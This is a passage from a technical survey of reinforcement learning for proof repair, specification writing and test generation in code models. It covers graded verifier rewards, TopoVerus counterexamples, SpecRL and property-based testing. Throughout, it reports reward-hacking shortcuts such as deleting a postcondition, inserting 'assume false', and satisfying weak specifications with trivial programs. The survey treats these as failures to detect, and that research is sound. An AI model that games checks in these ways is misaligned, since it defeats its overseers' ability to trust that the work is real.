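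Ma and colleagues guard against this with an integrity audit that overrides the verifier. One check compares the submission's specification with the original, clause by clause. A second looks for assumptions, unproved lemmas and instructions to skip verification that were not in the original program. The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 · [specification changed] − 3 · [proof check failed] + 2 · [verified and passed both checks],

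where a true bracket counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Three invented submissions for the search task would score as follows:

| Submission | Ω | Penalty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code without I2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Deletes P3 and returns the array's length | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The full program above | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If these three submissions formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be −0.43, −0.95 and 1.38. Without the third, the first two would get 1 and −1, so training would still favor the first, which is the honest attempt. A reward based only on the verifier's verdict would give the second full marks and the first nothing.

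Partial credit is a crude measure of progress, though. Suppose a submission keeps the specification and immediately returns the array's length. It satisfies P1, satisfies P2 vacuously and fails only P3, so this useless program scores 0.67, the same as a correct program that lacks a line of proof. Only the correct program can earn the bonus with better annotations alone.

Submitting "assume false" scores lower than submitting nothing, which gets −1.5. Early in training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. Some of these failures were innocent, such as rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop in a task that allowed only new annotations. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. However, the second check relies on a list of known tricks for each language, so it would miss any trick not on the list.

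One DafnyBench task had no valid solution. It required a method to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x is more than 2, but no such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model worked this out and wrote "assume false", and Dafny reported success. The submission failed both checks and scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Training on a task like this can only teach a model what to avoid.

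*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for impossible tasks before an agent starts work. The tool translates a task's description and its tests separately into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. On real software tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the tool with its best-performing model proved a conflict in 51.1% of cases. A manual review found that 52 of 60 such proofs matched the original task. The impossible contract above would need less work, because a single input with no permitted output shows that no program can satisfy it.

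### Graded credit against pass or fail

The largest model that Ma and colleagues trained was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which its final program passed both the verifier and the audit:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
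| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The pass-or-fail run used the same audit, settings and number of training steps as the graded run. The model trained on the graded reward solved 28 more of the 124 code-generation tasks than the one trained on the pass-or-fail reward, but only two more of the 129 repair tasks.

Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gap to groups where every attempt fails, because only the graded reward can still rank those attempts. But the untrained model solved about two-thirds of both the code-generation and the repair tasks, so overall difficulty does not explain why partial credit helped only with code generation. Perhaps the code-generation failures were more concentrated on tasks that the model never solved. The lack of probes may also have made partial credit less informative in repair. Repeated runs would show how much of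 the difference is due to chance.

Annotation repair on SWE-Proof is better evidence that a model can learn from partial credit. SWE-Proof is based on real issues in Python projects, and its proofs are much longer. Before training, the 35B model completed only 3.1% of the held-out repairs, so most of its early training signal came from partial credit. After training, it completed 68.8%. There was no pass-or-fail run for comparison. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer never exceeded 3.4%, so partial credit did not help when the proofs were too far beyond a model's ability.

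Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at both tasks. Ma and colleagues argue that a finished proof does not show what to do when a proof attempt fails. But the fine-tuning examples were single answers, while the test allowed 20 turns, so the training may have disrupted the model's use of its tools. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on reference proofs in general.

The 93.5% includes help from a second model. Ma and colleagues train this "proof specialist" to repair annotations, freeze its weights, have it rewrite the annotations of every submission, and count the better of the two versions. Without the specialist, the graded-reward run still reached 88.7%, compared with 71.0% for the pass-or-fail run, which used its own specialist.

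All these scores are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues tested the model on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported the best checkpoint. Their main 35B runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, which gave each at least 22 chances at a lucky score. With 124 tasks, chance alone can move a result by several percentage points. The untrained model was tested only once, so the gain over it is probably overstated. The other training methods also reported their best checkpoints, so this choice is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between the two rewards.

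Training also made the model better at recovering from failure. On DafnyBench code generation, the share of first submissions that verified rose from 52.8% early to 66.9% late in training. When the first submission failed, the chance of eventually succeeding rose from 38.2% to 53.7%. Such recovery was rare in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), where a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts and saw the verifier's report after each failure. Of 90 successful episodes in the validation logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. Tan found that after a failure, the model often submitted an almost empty program.

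### Other benchmarks and real patches

The models that write driving plans trained and tested mostly on the same rules. In DafnyBench, each program has its own specification, so even the ordinary held-out score measures performance on new ones. Ma and colleagues also tested the trained 35B models on three sets of programs based on HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. These scores played no part in choosing the checkpoints, which makes them a cleaner test:

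| Verifier and language | Annotation repair, before and after | Code generation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
| Nagini, for Python | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
| Verus, for Rust | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

The Dafny and Verus tests used the model trained on DafnyBench, and the Nagini test used the one trained on SWE-Proof. Neither training set included Rust or Verus, although the original model's training data must have included some Rust. On Verus code generation, the number of solved tasks rose from 16 to 34 out of 93, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On Verus repair, the gain was only three tasks.

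Some of the transfer may come from better use of the tools. Across the six tests, the untrained model ended 2% to 13% of episodes without submitting anything, while the trained models always submitted. This difference explains little of the Verus result, because the untrained model failed to submit in only about two of the 93 code-generation episodes. The trained model also had more trouble with the format on Verus, where 70.4% of its turns had no valid action, compared with 51.0% for the untrained model. It still solved twice as many tasks, which suggests it had learned something about programs and proofs that was not specific to Dafny.

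In a harder test, the model had to fix real software. Each SWE-Proof issue comes with a specification for a Nagini program that models the behavior the fix requires. The model wrote and proved this program, and wrote a patch for the actual project. Ma and colleagues judged the patch with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The model resolved 79 of 109 held-out issues (72.5%), up from 65 (59.6%). More than half of the 109 issues came from projects absent from the training data.

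At the checkpoint with 79 working patches, the model had proved 95 of the Nagini programs. At least 16 issues therefore had a verified program but a patch that did not resolve them. This can happen because the proof covers the model of the behavior, not the patch itself.

It is also unclear how much the proofs contributed to the better patches. The training reward included project test results on the training issues, so the model may have learned to write patches from those. A run rewarded only for passing tests would separate the two effects. A run without the proof specialist went from 62.4% to 68.8% with no clear upward trend, but it kept the rewards for proofs.

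### Specifications that are too weak

An audit can ensure that a specification stays unchanged, but not that it is strong enough. Tan ran into this problem when training a 7-billion-parameter model on programming exercises translated into Dafny. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 meant a verified program and 0.1 a program that compiled but failed verification. The checker rejected changed specifications and "assume false", so the increase looked like real progress.

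Tan then read some of the programs. One exercise posed a packing problem, but its only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Another exercise asked for the area of a farm that remained after some land was taken up. Its specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called that function. Both programs met their specifications, so no audit of the submissions could have found a fault. Tan examined only five exercises at each checkpoint, so the examples show how the model gained reward but not how common these shortcuts were.

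To remove such tasks, Tan had a language model rate how faithful, revealing and difficult each specification was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a broader collection. On these, a new run of the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The 30-billion-parameter model, with four attempts, started at 5.4% and ended at 31.1%. Tan describes this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but those two figures come from different models with different numbers of attempts.

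Better specifications also made the pass-or-fail part of the reward less informative. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, only about a third of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs to learn from that part of the reward. Filtering made the reward more accurate but increased the need for partial credit.

DafnyBench has weak specifications too. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) tests whether a specification is equivalent to its code, meaning that the specification fully determines what the code does. Only 43.09% of DafnyBench programs passed, the lowest share among the benchmarks compared. Some of the programs that failed may have adequate specifications that the tool could not prove equivalent. Even so, some of the programs counted in the 93.5% may do much less than the human-written originals. Running them on tests for the original programs would show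 how many.

### Testing specifications with wrong outputs

A model that writes specifications has an even stronger incentive to make them weak, because "ensures true" is easy to prove for any program. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used feedback from the Dafny verifier to train models to write specifications. They also measured whether a model's specification was stronger than a reference specification, but the reference can also be weak.

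*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each specification against outputs that it should reject. The method runs a program on an input, replaces the output with a wrong one and checks whether the specification rejects it. Any wrong output that the specification accepts is a counterexample, showing that the specification does not fully describe the program.

For example, one program returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Its tests include the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A specification that covers only nonempty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. Also requiring the result to be in the array rules out 14 and 100, which raises the score to 3/4. Dafny can prove the program correct against either specification, so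 a reward based only on the verifier's verdict would be the same for both.

The reward is 0.05 for readable code, another 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The two specifications would earn 0.625 and 0.875. A model gets nothing for "ensures true", for assumptions or for changing the program.

A second program, which reports whether a list contains a name, also shows why graded rewards help. The reference specification required only that a positive answer be correct, so it allowed the program to answer "no" every time and rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to beat the reference added a condition for the first item in the list, which led to five rejections. That was enough to earn the full pass-or-fail reward, so training gave it no incentive to improve further. The model trained by Huang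 and colleagues wrote a specification that covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

Average gains were smaller. Huang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on 232 longer programs from a different source, with eight attempts at each:

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Plus reward for beating the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
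| Plus reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The verifier is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, it rejected more wrong outputs but proved fewer programs than before reinforcement learning. The extreme case is the postcondition "ensures false", which rejects every output, right or wrong.

A finite set of wrong outputs can also miss a gap in the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) separates the tests that a tool can use as feedback from those that determine its score. This shows whether a specification improved in general or only on the tests used to correct it.

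The wrong outputs in *SpecRL* come from running the program, so if the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug perfectly gets the full score. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of the problem instead, and rewards models for Lean specifications that accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, using tests prepared before the model writes anything. With four attempts per problem, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 14.3% to 84.3% on 300 held-out problems, and from 21.9% to 90.5% on Verina, a separate benchmark. Tests and language-model judges determined these scores.

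Wang and colleagues built the 300 reference problems automatically, and all of them passed the tests and the judges, but expert reviewers still found errors in 21. Each problem has two versions of its postcondition, one for proofs and one that a computer can run on tests, along with a proof that the two agree. In nine problems, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof was valid even though the specification was wrong.

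## Code models that write a counterexample before repairing a proof

The graded reward that Ma and colleagues used depends on how many proof obligations fail, but not on the program states that make them fail. Verus, the verifier for Rust, usually doesn't report those states in a usable form. In one related project, a solver finds these states while a language model repairs the proof. In another, Sun and colleagues trained a language model, TopoVerus, to write the states itself.

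### A claim about days not yet processed

Both projects concentrate on loop invariants, the claims that must hold before a loop starts and after every iteration. One of the programs that TopoVerus repaired finds the largest profit from buying on one day and selling on a later one. In simplified form:

```
max_profit = 0
min_price = largest possible number
for i in 0 .. price.len()
  invariant
    forall j    :: 0 <= j < i ==> min_price <= price[j]           // M
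    forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < price.len()
                   ==> price[k] - price[j] <= max_profit          // P
{
  min_price  = min(min_price, price[i])
  max_profit = max(max_profit, price[i] - min_price)
}
```

The program is correct, but invariant P is wrong. Verus reports only that P does not hold before the loop. TopoVerus wrote a counterexample with the prices [5, 3, 7]. Before the first iteration, i and max_profit are both 0, but P covers every pair of days, including buying at 5 and selling at 7. P therefore requires 7 − 5 ≤ 0, which is false.

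These values show that the range of k is too wide. Before the loop has processed any prices, max_profit can't account for all of them. Replacing "k < price.len()" with "k < i" limits P to the days processed so far, so P covers no pairs at the start and all of them once the loop has finished.

An invariant can also hold at the start but fail after an iteration. Suppose P is correct but M is missing. The remaining invariant allows a state with the same prices, i = 2, max_profit = 0 and min_price = 100. P holds there, because buying at 5 and selling at 3 makes a loss. The next iteration sets min_price to 7 and leaves max_profit at 0, although buying at 3 and selling at 7 would earn 4. This state never occurs in a real run, where min_price would be 3 by then. But Verus relies only on the invariants, so the proof fails until M rules the state out.

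If the counterexample is a state that can really occur, an invariant is too strong and needs to be weakened. If the state is impossible, the invariants are too weak and need to be strengthened.

### Asking a solver at run time

Verus relies on the SMT solver Z3, but Z3's output rarely provides a usable counterexample. *ExVerus* shows why with a program that finds the largest number in an array. Verus generated a 7,083-line query for the program. Z3 returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log, which described an array of 1,681 elements and left most of their values unspecified. Verus's developers have decided to stop supporting counterexamples because the values were misleading.

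In *ExVerus*, a language model writes a much smaller query that uses the program's own variables and may fix the array's length, for example at 2. In one example, Z3 returned the array [−1, −1] with i = 1 and a supposed maximum of 0. No real run reaches this state, because 0 isn't in the array, so the invariants that allowed it were too weak.

The language model can make mistakes in the query, so the system checks counterexamples to invariants. It copies the loop's body into a separate function, inserts the counterexample's values, and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. If the original error was that an iteration broke an invariant, the assertions before the body must pass and one after it must fail. The language model then judges whether the counterexample's state can occur, and proposes up to five repairs that either correct an invariant or strengthen the set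 of invariants. The system gives priority to the repair that rules out the most counterexamples.

On 266 disguised versions of benchmark programs, five language models averaged a success rate of 63.6% with Verus's error messages alone, 66.2% with unchecked counterexamples and expert advice in the prompt, and 73.9% with the full system. Checking may therefore matter more than the counterexamples themselves, but the full system also chose among several repairs at each step, which could explain part of the gain.

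Another experiment gave the system one counterexample per broken proof. Verus accepted 71% of the repairs that ruled out the counterexample and 25% of those that did not. A proof that passes rules out every real counterexample, so the counterexample was probably wrong or missing for the 38 repairs that passed without ruling it out.

### Training a model to write the failing state

TopoVerus is based on QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Given a failed proof and Verus's error message, it writes a state, an execution trace and a description of the violation. It then writes a repair plan and the complete program with a new proof. It predicts the state and trace itself instead of getting the counterexample from a solver.

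Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 461 repairs of 249 programs. The teacher model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the counterexamples and plans for these repairs. Its input included both the failed proof and the correct one, so it could work backward from the answer.

Sun and colleagues then used GRPO on the same 249 programs, with eight attempts per problem. The reward for an attempt is

R = S · [G · (R_pass + λ₁ · R_order) + λ₂ · R_format],

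where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. R_pass is 1 if Verus accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the attempt changed only proof annotations. If it changed the code or the specification, S is 0 and so is the whole reward. R_format gives up to 0.4 for including the required parts, such as the state and the trace. G lowers the main reward if the counterexample or the plan is missing, which discourages the model from going back to ordinary reasoning.

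The code is fixed, so the model cannot exploit a weak specification the way Tan's models did, by writing a trivial program. It could still add an annotation such as "assume false", which changes neither the code nor the specification. Catching that requires another check, like the one in Ma and colleagues' audit.

No part of the reward depends on whether the counterexample is true. Suppose three of the eight attempts pass, and one of those three contains a false trace. If we ignore the other terms, all three get the same advantage of about 1.29, so training makes the false trace more likely along with the correct proof. Training selects for text that tends to come before a successful repair.

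### Prerequisites first

A failed proof often has several missing or incorrect invariants, and the order in which the model repairs them can matter. In the profit program, a counterexample to P may contain an absurd value of min_price if the model hasn't yet written M. Sun and colleagues therefore added R_order, which rewards the model for writing an invariant's prerequisites before the invariant.

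They find the prerequisites by running Verus on subsets of the invariants in a correct proof. A subset is inductive if its invariants hold at the start and every iteration preserves them without relying on invariants outside the subset. Invariant M is a prerequisite of invariant P if every inductive subset that contains P also contains M. Of the programs they analyzed, 98% had eight or fewer invariants, so each of these had at most 255 subsets to try. Analyzing 531 programs took about an hour, and they did it only once, before training.

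R_order is the product of two shares:

R_order = (share of the correct proof's invariants that the attempt includes) × (share of prerequisites that come before the invariants that need them).

The second share counts only pairs in which the attempt includes both invariants. Suppose invariant C depends on A and B. An attempt that writes A, C, B includes all three invariants but puts only one of the two prerequisites before C, so it scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. An attempt that leaves out B and writes A, C scores 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67. The formula therefore penalizes a misplaced invariant more than a missing one, although only the attempt with all three is likely to pass Verus.

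Like the graded reward for proof obligations, R_order gives failed attempts partial credit, in this case for the invariants they include. Any improvement could come from this partial credit, the ordering, or both.

### Results on 471 problems

Sun and colleagues tested four versions of the model on seven sets of Verus problems. Each version had one chain of up to ten repair steps per problem and received Verus's errors after each failure. All four got this same feedback, so differences between them come from training. The table combines results from the four smallest sets, which resemble the training data.

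| Model | All 471 | Disguised programs (266) | VeriCogen (89) | Systems code (53) | Four smaller sets (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning | 39.3% | 42.9% | 38.2% | 15.1% | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuned on counterexamples | 50.5% | 55.3% | 48.3% | 9.4% | 68.3% |
| Plus pass-or-fail reward | 53.7% | 58.6% | 44.9% | 24.5% | 69.8% |
| Plus pass-or-fail and ordering rewards | 61.6% | 69.9% | 49.4% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
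| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 55.9% | 62.0% | 26.7% | 75.5% | 55.6% |

The largest gain, 11.2 percentage points, came from fine-tuning on counterexamples instead of ordinary reasoning. The pass-or-fail reward added 3.2 points, and the ordering reward another 7.9. Sun and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of these differences, particularly the smallest, may be due to chance.

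On 24 problems that both reward-trained versions solved, the ordering reward raised the share of prerequisites in the right place from 43.8% to 95.8%. It is less clear that the new order helped, because Verus assumes all of a loop's invariants together at the start of an iteration, so rearranging them seldom affects whether a proof passes. The 24 problems came from the four smaller sets, where both versions solved 44 of 63 problems. In a separate run on those sets, the version with the ordering reward solved only one more problem than the other at every limit of eight steps or more. A version rewarded for including the right invariants in any order would show whether the order matters.

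Training may also have made the model's proofs slightly less varied. With three chains per problem, the ordering reward raised success by only 4.3 points, from 67.9% to 72.2%. The tests were all in Verus, so they don't show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

### Do the counterexamples help other models?

Training on counterexamples might help because the failing values are informative, or because the model has learned a useful routine. To look at the text separately, Sun and colleagues took 118 failed proofs and gave three other language models a diagnosis written by each version. The other models' weights stayed the same, and so did the failed proof and Verus's error message. The table shows how often they then repaired the proof:

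| Version that wrote the diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 11.9% | 31.4% | 13.6% |
| Counterexamples, fine-tuning only | 15.3% | 32.2% | 12.7% |
| Plus pass-or-fail reward | 19.5% | 33.1% | 15.3% |
| Plus pass-or-fail and ordering rewards | 19.5% | 39.0% | 15.3% |

DeepSeek and Sonnet each made nine more repairs with the best counterexamples than with ordinary reasoning, and Qwen3-Coder made two more. Sun and colleagues describe the gain as up to 64.3%, which is DeepSeek's relative improvement from 14 repairs to 23.

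The counterexample format alone hardly helped the other models. The fine-tuned version's counterexamples led to four more repairs by DeepSeek, one more by Sonnet and one fewer by Qwen3-Coder. The same fine-tuning had greatly improved the model's own repairs, so much of that improvement may come from writing a state, a trace and a violation before the proof, more than from facts that another model could use. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the counterexamples more informative, although the numbers are small.

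### Useful without being true

A diagnosis can help without containing a valid counterexample. In another of TopoVerus's repairs, the program cubes each number in an array. The function's preconditions guarantee that the cubes fit into 32 bits, but the loop invariants did not repeat this guarantee, so Verus reported a possible overflow. The model wrote the array [10, 20, 30] as a counterexample, but its cubes cause no overflow. A counterexample to the failed obligation would need a number such as 2,000, which the loop invariants allowed even though the preconditions did not. The description of the violation also stated the correct repair, which was to add the preconditions' limits to the loop invariants. A model that read this description could fix the proof without using the array.

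*ExVerus* includes a similar case from cluster-management software. A coding agent had failed twice to prove that a certain property, once true, stays true. When asked for a counterexample, the agent described two successive states of the cluster but showed no violation, because the property was true. It noticed that the proof lacked a reason why the property carries over from one state to the next, and then completed the proof. This was a single case that the researchers selected.

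Some of the counterexamples are wrong. For the binary search with the overly wide index range, Sun and colleagues show a diagnosis that checks position 1, although the range in the state it gives contains only position 2. The diagnosis also includes an invented value for another variable, but it points to the right invariant and correctly identifies the boundary as the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the model's counterexamples aren't guaranteed to be valid, but they don't report how many are false.

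Successful repairs are weak evidence that the counterexamples are true. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models solved arithmetic word problems by writing out steps that a program could check. The share of correct answers that came with invalid steps rose from 0.5% on problems needing 15 operations to 31.6% on problems needing 23.

Training on false steps doesn't necessarily hurt either. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers on solutions preceded by a formal solver's steps. Replacing those steps with ones unrelated to the problem made little difference, and even improved results on unfamiliar problems. *Position* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned on incorrect steps and correct answers answered questions better than models fine-tuned on correct steps. Proof repair may differ, because a concrete failing state can identify the faulty invariant,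 as it did with the prices. But given both papers' results, it isn't safe to assume that the values explain the 11.2-point gain.

Sun and colleagues could test this question fairly easily by fine-tuning a version of the model on counterexamples with scrambled values and seeing whether it does worse. They could also run the automatic check from *ExVerus* on the model's counterexamples to invariants, then compare how often repairs succeed after true and false counterexamples.

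### When writing a diagnosis hurts

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, found the opposite effect on a model's own repairs, which succeeded less often when the model learned to write an explanation first. They broke correct Lean proofs by swapping in similar theorems or proof commands, or by having a language model rewrite lines. This gave them about 260,000 failed proofs, each with the compiler's error message. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to write only the corrected proof repaired 31.2% of held-out failures. When it also learned to write an explanation and a suggested fix before the proof, it repaired 27.4%. Two 8-billion-parameter models also did worse with explanations.

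The explanations still helped another model. DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs with the trained model's explanations, but only 4% with explanations from the same model before training. The language model that wrote the training explanations had seen the correct proofs, and many of its suggested fixes named the exact replacement. The trained model may have likewise learned to include the answer in its explanations, which would fit with DeepSeek doing only slightly better than the trained model did alone.

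Sun and colleagues' teacher model also had the advantage of seeing the correct proof. They report no result for QwQ-32B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the teacher's data as a whole contributed to their model's performance. The two studies' results may differ because Wang and colleagues' diagnoses were short prose explanations without concrete values. The difference may also arise because Wang and colleagues' models had only one attempt, while TopoVerus had up to ten steps.

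### Disguised programs and real systems

The disguised programs account for 30 of the 37 additional problems that the model solved with the ordering reward. If each of the seven problem sets counts equally, the overall gain shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.0.

These programs are a limited test of transfer. *ExVerus* says that a language model created them from an existing set, VerusBench, by renaming variables, adding unused code and complicating the control flow. Sun and colleagues report that no test problem was in the training data, but their test includes only 26 VerusBench problems, and they class VerusBench as familiar material. The model therefore probably trained on the originals of many of these programs. Success on them shows that the model does not depend on familiar names and layouts, but the invariants it has to find may be much the same as in the originals.

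The systems code is a harder test, with 53 problems from software that manages computer clusters, memory and an operating system. Fine-tuning on counterexamples lowered the number solved from eight to five. The pass-or-fail reward raised it to 13, and adding the ordering reward raised it to 16. Training on small programs seems to have carried over somewhat, but mostly through reinforcement learning rather than the counterexample format. Sonnet 4.5 solved about 40 of the 53 without any of this training.

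## Failing tests as training signal for code models

TopoVerus generates its own counterexamples, and some of them are false. Property-based testing avoids this because it reports only inputs on which the stated property failed. It also works on ordinary code without proof annotations.

### From a property to the smallest failing input

Suppose a function should sort a list of whole numbers, but a programmer wrote this:

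```
def sort_list(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Turning the list into a set removes duplicates, so the function works only on lists without repeated numbers.

A tester can describe correct sorting with two properties. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The faulty function always satisfies the ordering property. It would also pass the check `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, because comparing sets ignores how often a number occurs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give their bug-hunting agent this check as an example in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*.

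The tool then generates random lists, such as [17, −4, 8, 17, 60, 3]. The function returns [−4, 3, 8, 17, 60], which is missing a 17, so the input list is a counterexample.

The next step is shrinking, which simplifies a failing input while checking that it still fails. A common method is to delete chunks of the input. Neither half of this list fails alone, so the tool tries smaller chunks. Deleting the last two numbers leaves [17, −4, 8, 17], which still fails. Deleting −4 and 8 leaves [17, 17], which also fails, but [17] passes. If the tool then lowers both numbers together, it reaches [0, 0], for which the function returns [0].

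When a property-based testing tool shrinks a failing input, it checks only that the property still fails. If a function has two bugs, shrinking can therefore turn an input that exposes one into an input that exposes the other.

### Whether a smaller input teaches more

The shrunken list makes the fault easier to see, but more explanations of the fault are consistent with it. A function that returned only the first number would also turn [0, 0] into [0], but the output for the original list rules this out. The small test is also easier to pass with a bad repair. For example, returning the list unchanged whenever all its numbers are equal would pass the small test but still fail on the original list.

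The evidence so far comes from putting failing inputs in prompts. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, gave language models 200 faulty programs from programming contests, each with an input that made it fail. They shrank the inputs by deleting chunks and checking that the faulty program and a correct one still gave different outputs. With the shrunken inputs, the models repaired up to 53.8% more programs within ten attempts than with the originals. However, the median original input was over 1 megabyte, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding a huge prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about inputs that are already short, such as a list of six numbers.

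*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model writes programs and another tests them against properties. A 2026 revision, titled *PGS*, compared the shortest, median and longest failing inputs available for each bug. The shortest led to the most repairs on all six sets of problems. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, the shortest inputs raised the share solved by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the longest. On four of the other sets, the difference was less than one point. The experiment selected short inputs and did not shrink long ones, but its results suggest that shrinking may help too.

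Training could give a different result. Many failing lists shrink to the same [0, 0], so a training set of shrunken inputs might lack the variety that helped the car detector in the *Scenic* experiments. Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on shrunken inputs with one trained on the originals.

### Properties in prompts and in rewards

The system that He and colleagues built uses two models, a tester and a writer, and changes only their prompts, not their weights. The tester proposes properties based on the problem description, discards any that contradict the example tests, and generates test inputs. The writer then receives a failing input, the program's output and the broken property, and has up to five attempts to repair the program. In their paper, He and colleagues report relative gains of 23.1% to 37.3% over earlier methods that use tests as feedback.

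Describing a failure as a broken property seems to help models fix code more than an ordinary failing test does. *PGS* compared the two on hard LiveCodeBench problems, where 28.1% of programs were correct before feedback. A failing test with the expected output raised this to 32.0%, and describing the same failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. But in another analysis, where 25.3% of programs gave wrong answers, the properties exposed only about half of those programs.

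*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) used property-based tests in a reward to train a 32-billion-parameter model to use largely unfamiliar programming libraries. A program scored 0.3 if it crashed while running, 0.5 if it ran but returned nothing, 0.7 if its output had the right type, and 1 if it also passed the property-based tests. A script generated these tests from information in the library's source code, such as each function's return type.

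Training raised the share of tasks solved from 28.5% to 61.4%. Much of this gain did not come from property-based tests, since the method also taught the model to reuse common sequences of library calls. Ordinary GRPO, scoring programs the same way, reached 52.7%, but that gain includes the effect of giving programs partial credit for running and for returning the right type. The reward also leaves out the input that made the program fail.

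No study seems to have isolated the effect of training a model on counterexamples from property-based testing. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same failures, giving one copy the failing input and the other only the fact that the program failed.

Bad properties could do more damage in training than in a prompt, where a model can ignore a false alarm. When Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of their agent's bug reports, they judged only 56% valid. A reward based on invalid reports would penalize correct programs. Training can also reward faulty programs if the properties are too weak. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues look for weak properties by having a language model write incorrect programs that satisfy them, much as *SpecRL* tested specifications with wrong outputs.

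### Training a model to break programs

Random generation can take a long time to find a rare failure. Another approach is to train a language model to read a program and write a test that the program fails. The test consists of an input and the expected output, so the model has to find an input that the program handles incorrectly and work out the correct output.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained such a test writer with GRPO. The test writer earns rewards for giving the correct expected output, making the faulty program fail and using the required format. To keep the task difficult, the method samples programs from another language model, whose weights stay fixed. The next targets are the programs that pass the test writer's latest test but fail the full set of human-written tests.

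Before training, the 7-billion-parameter test writer wrote a correct test that exposed the bug in 14.4% of 911 faulty programs. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs raised this to 34.0%, and adding new targets from the adversarial loop raised it to 37.0%, so most of the gain came from the fixed set. When Li and colleagues instead told the other model to plant subtle bugs, the test writer reached only 32.7%, which they attribute to planted bugs being unlike natural mistakes.

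Working out the expected output is a large part of the difficulty of writing these tests. Training rewarded one version of the test writer for any input that broke the program, even if it predicted the wrong output. Its inputs exposed the bug 62.6% of the time when a correct program supplied the expected output, but only 30.1% of its complete tests, which used its own expected output, were correct and exposed the bug. Property-based tests could avoid much of this drop because they do not need an expected output for each input.

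### Why soundness comes first

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. A test is sound if the reference program, a known correct solution, passes it. In the first stage of training, any sound test earns a reward of 1. In the second, the reward for a test with input I and expected output O is

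1 if C\*(I) = O and C_wrong(I) ≠ O, and 0 otherwise,

where C\* is the reference program and C_wrong is an incorrect program that the model itself wrote recently. Neither stage rewards tests copied from the problem description. For the faulty sorting function, the rewards would be:

| Input → expected output | Reference program | Faulty function | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
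| [2, 1] → [2, 1] | fails | fails | 0 | 0 |
| [2, 1] → [1, 2] | passes | passes | 1 | 0 |
| [0, 0] → [0, 0] | passes | fails | 1 | 1 |

Without the soundness condition, the test in the top row would be rewarded for breaking the faulty function, even though every correct sorting function fails it too. A model could exploit this by writing wrong expected outputs. Requiring both conditions from the start prevents that but makes success very rare. Xu and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model then received almost no reward for long periods, which gave GRPO little training signal. They therefore train for soundness until about 75% of the tests are sound, and only then require the tests to break a program.

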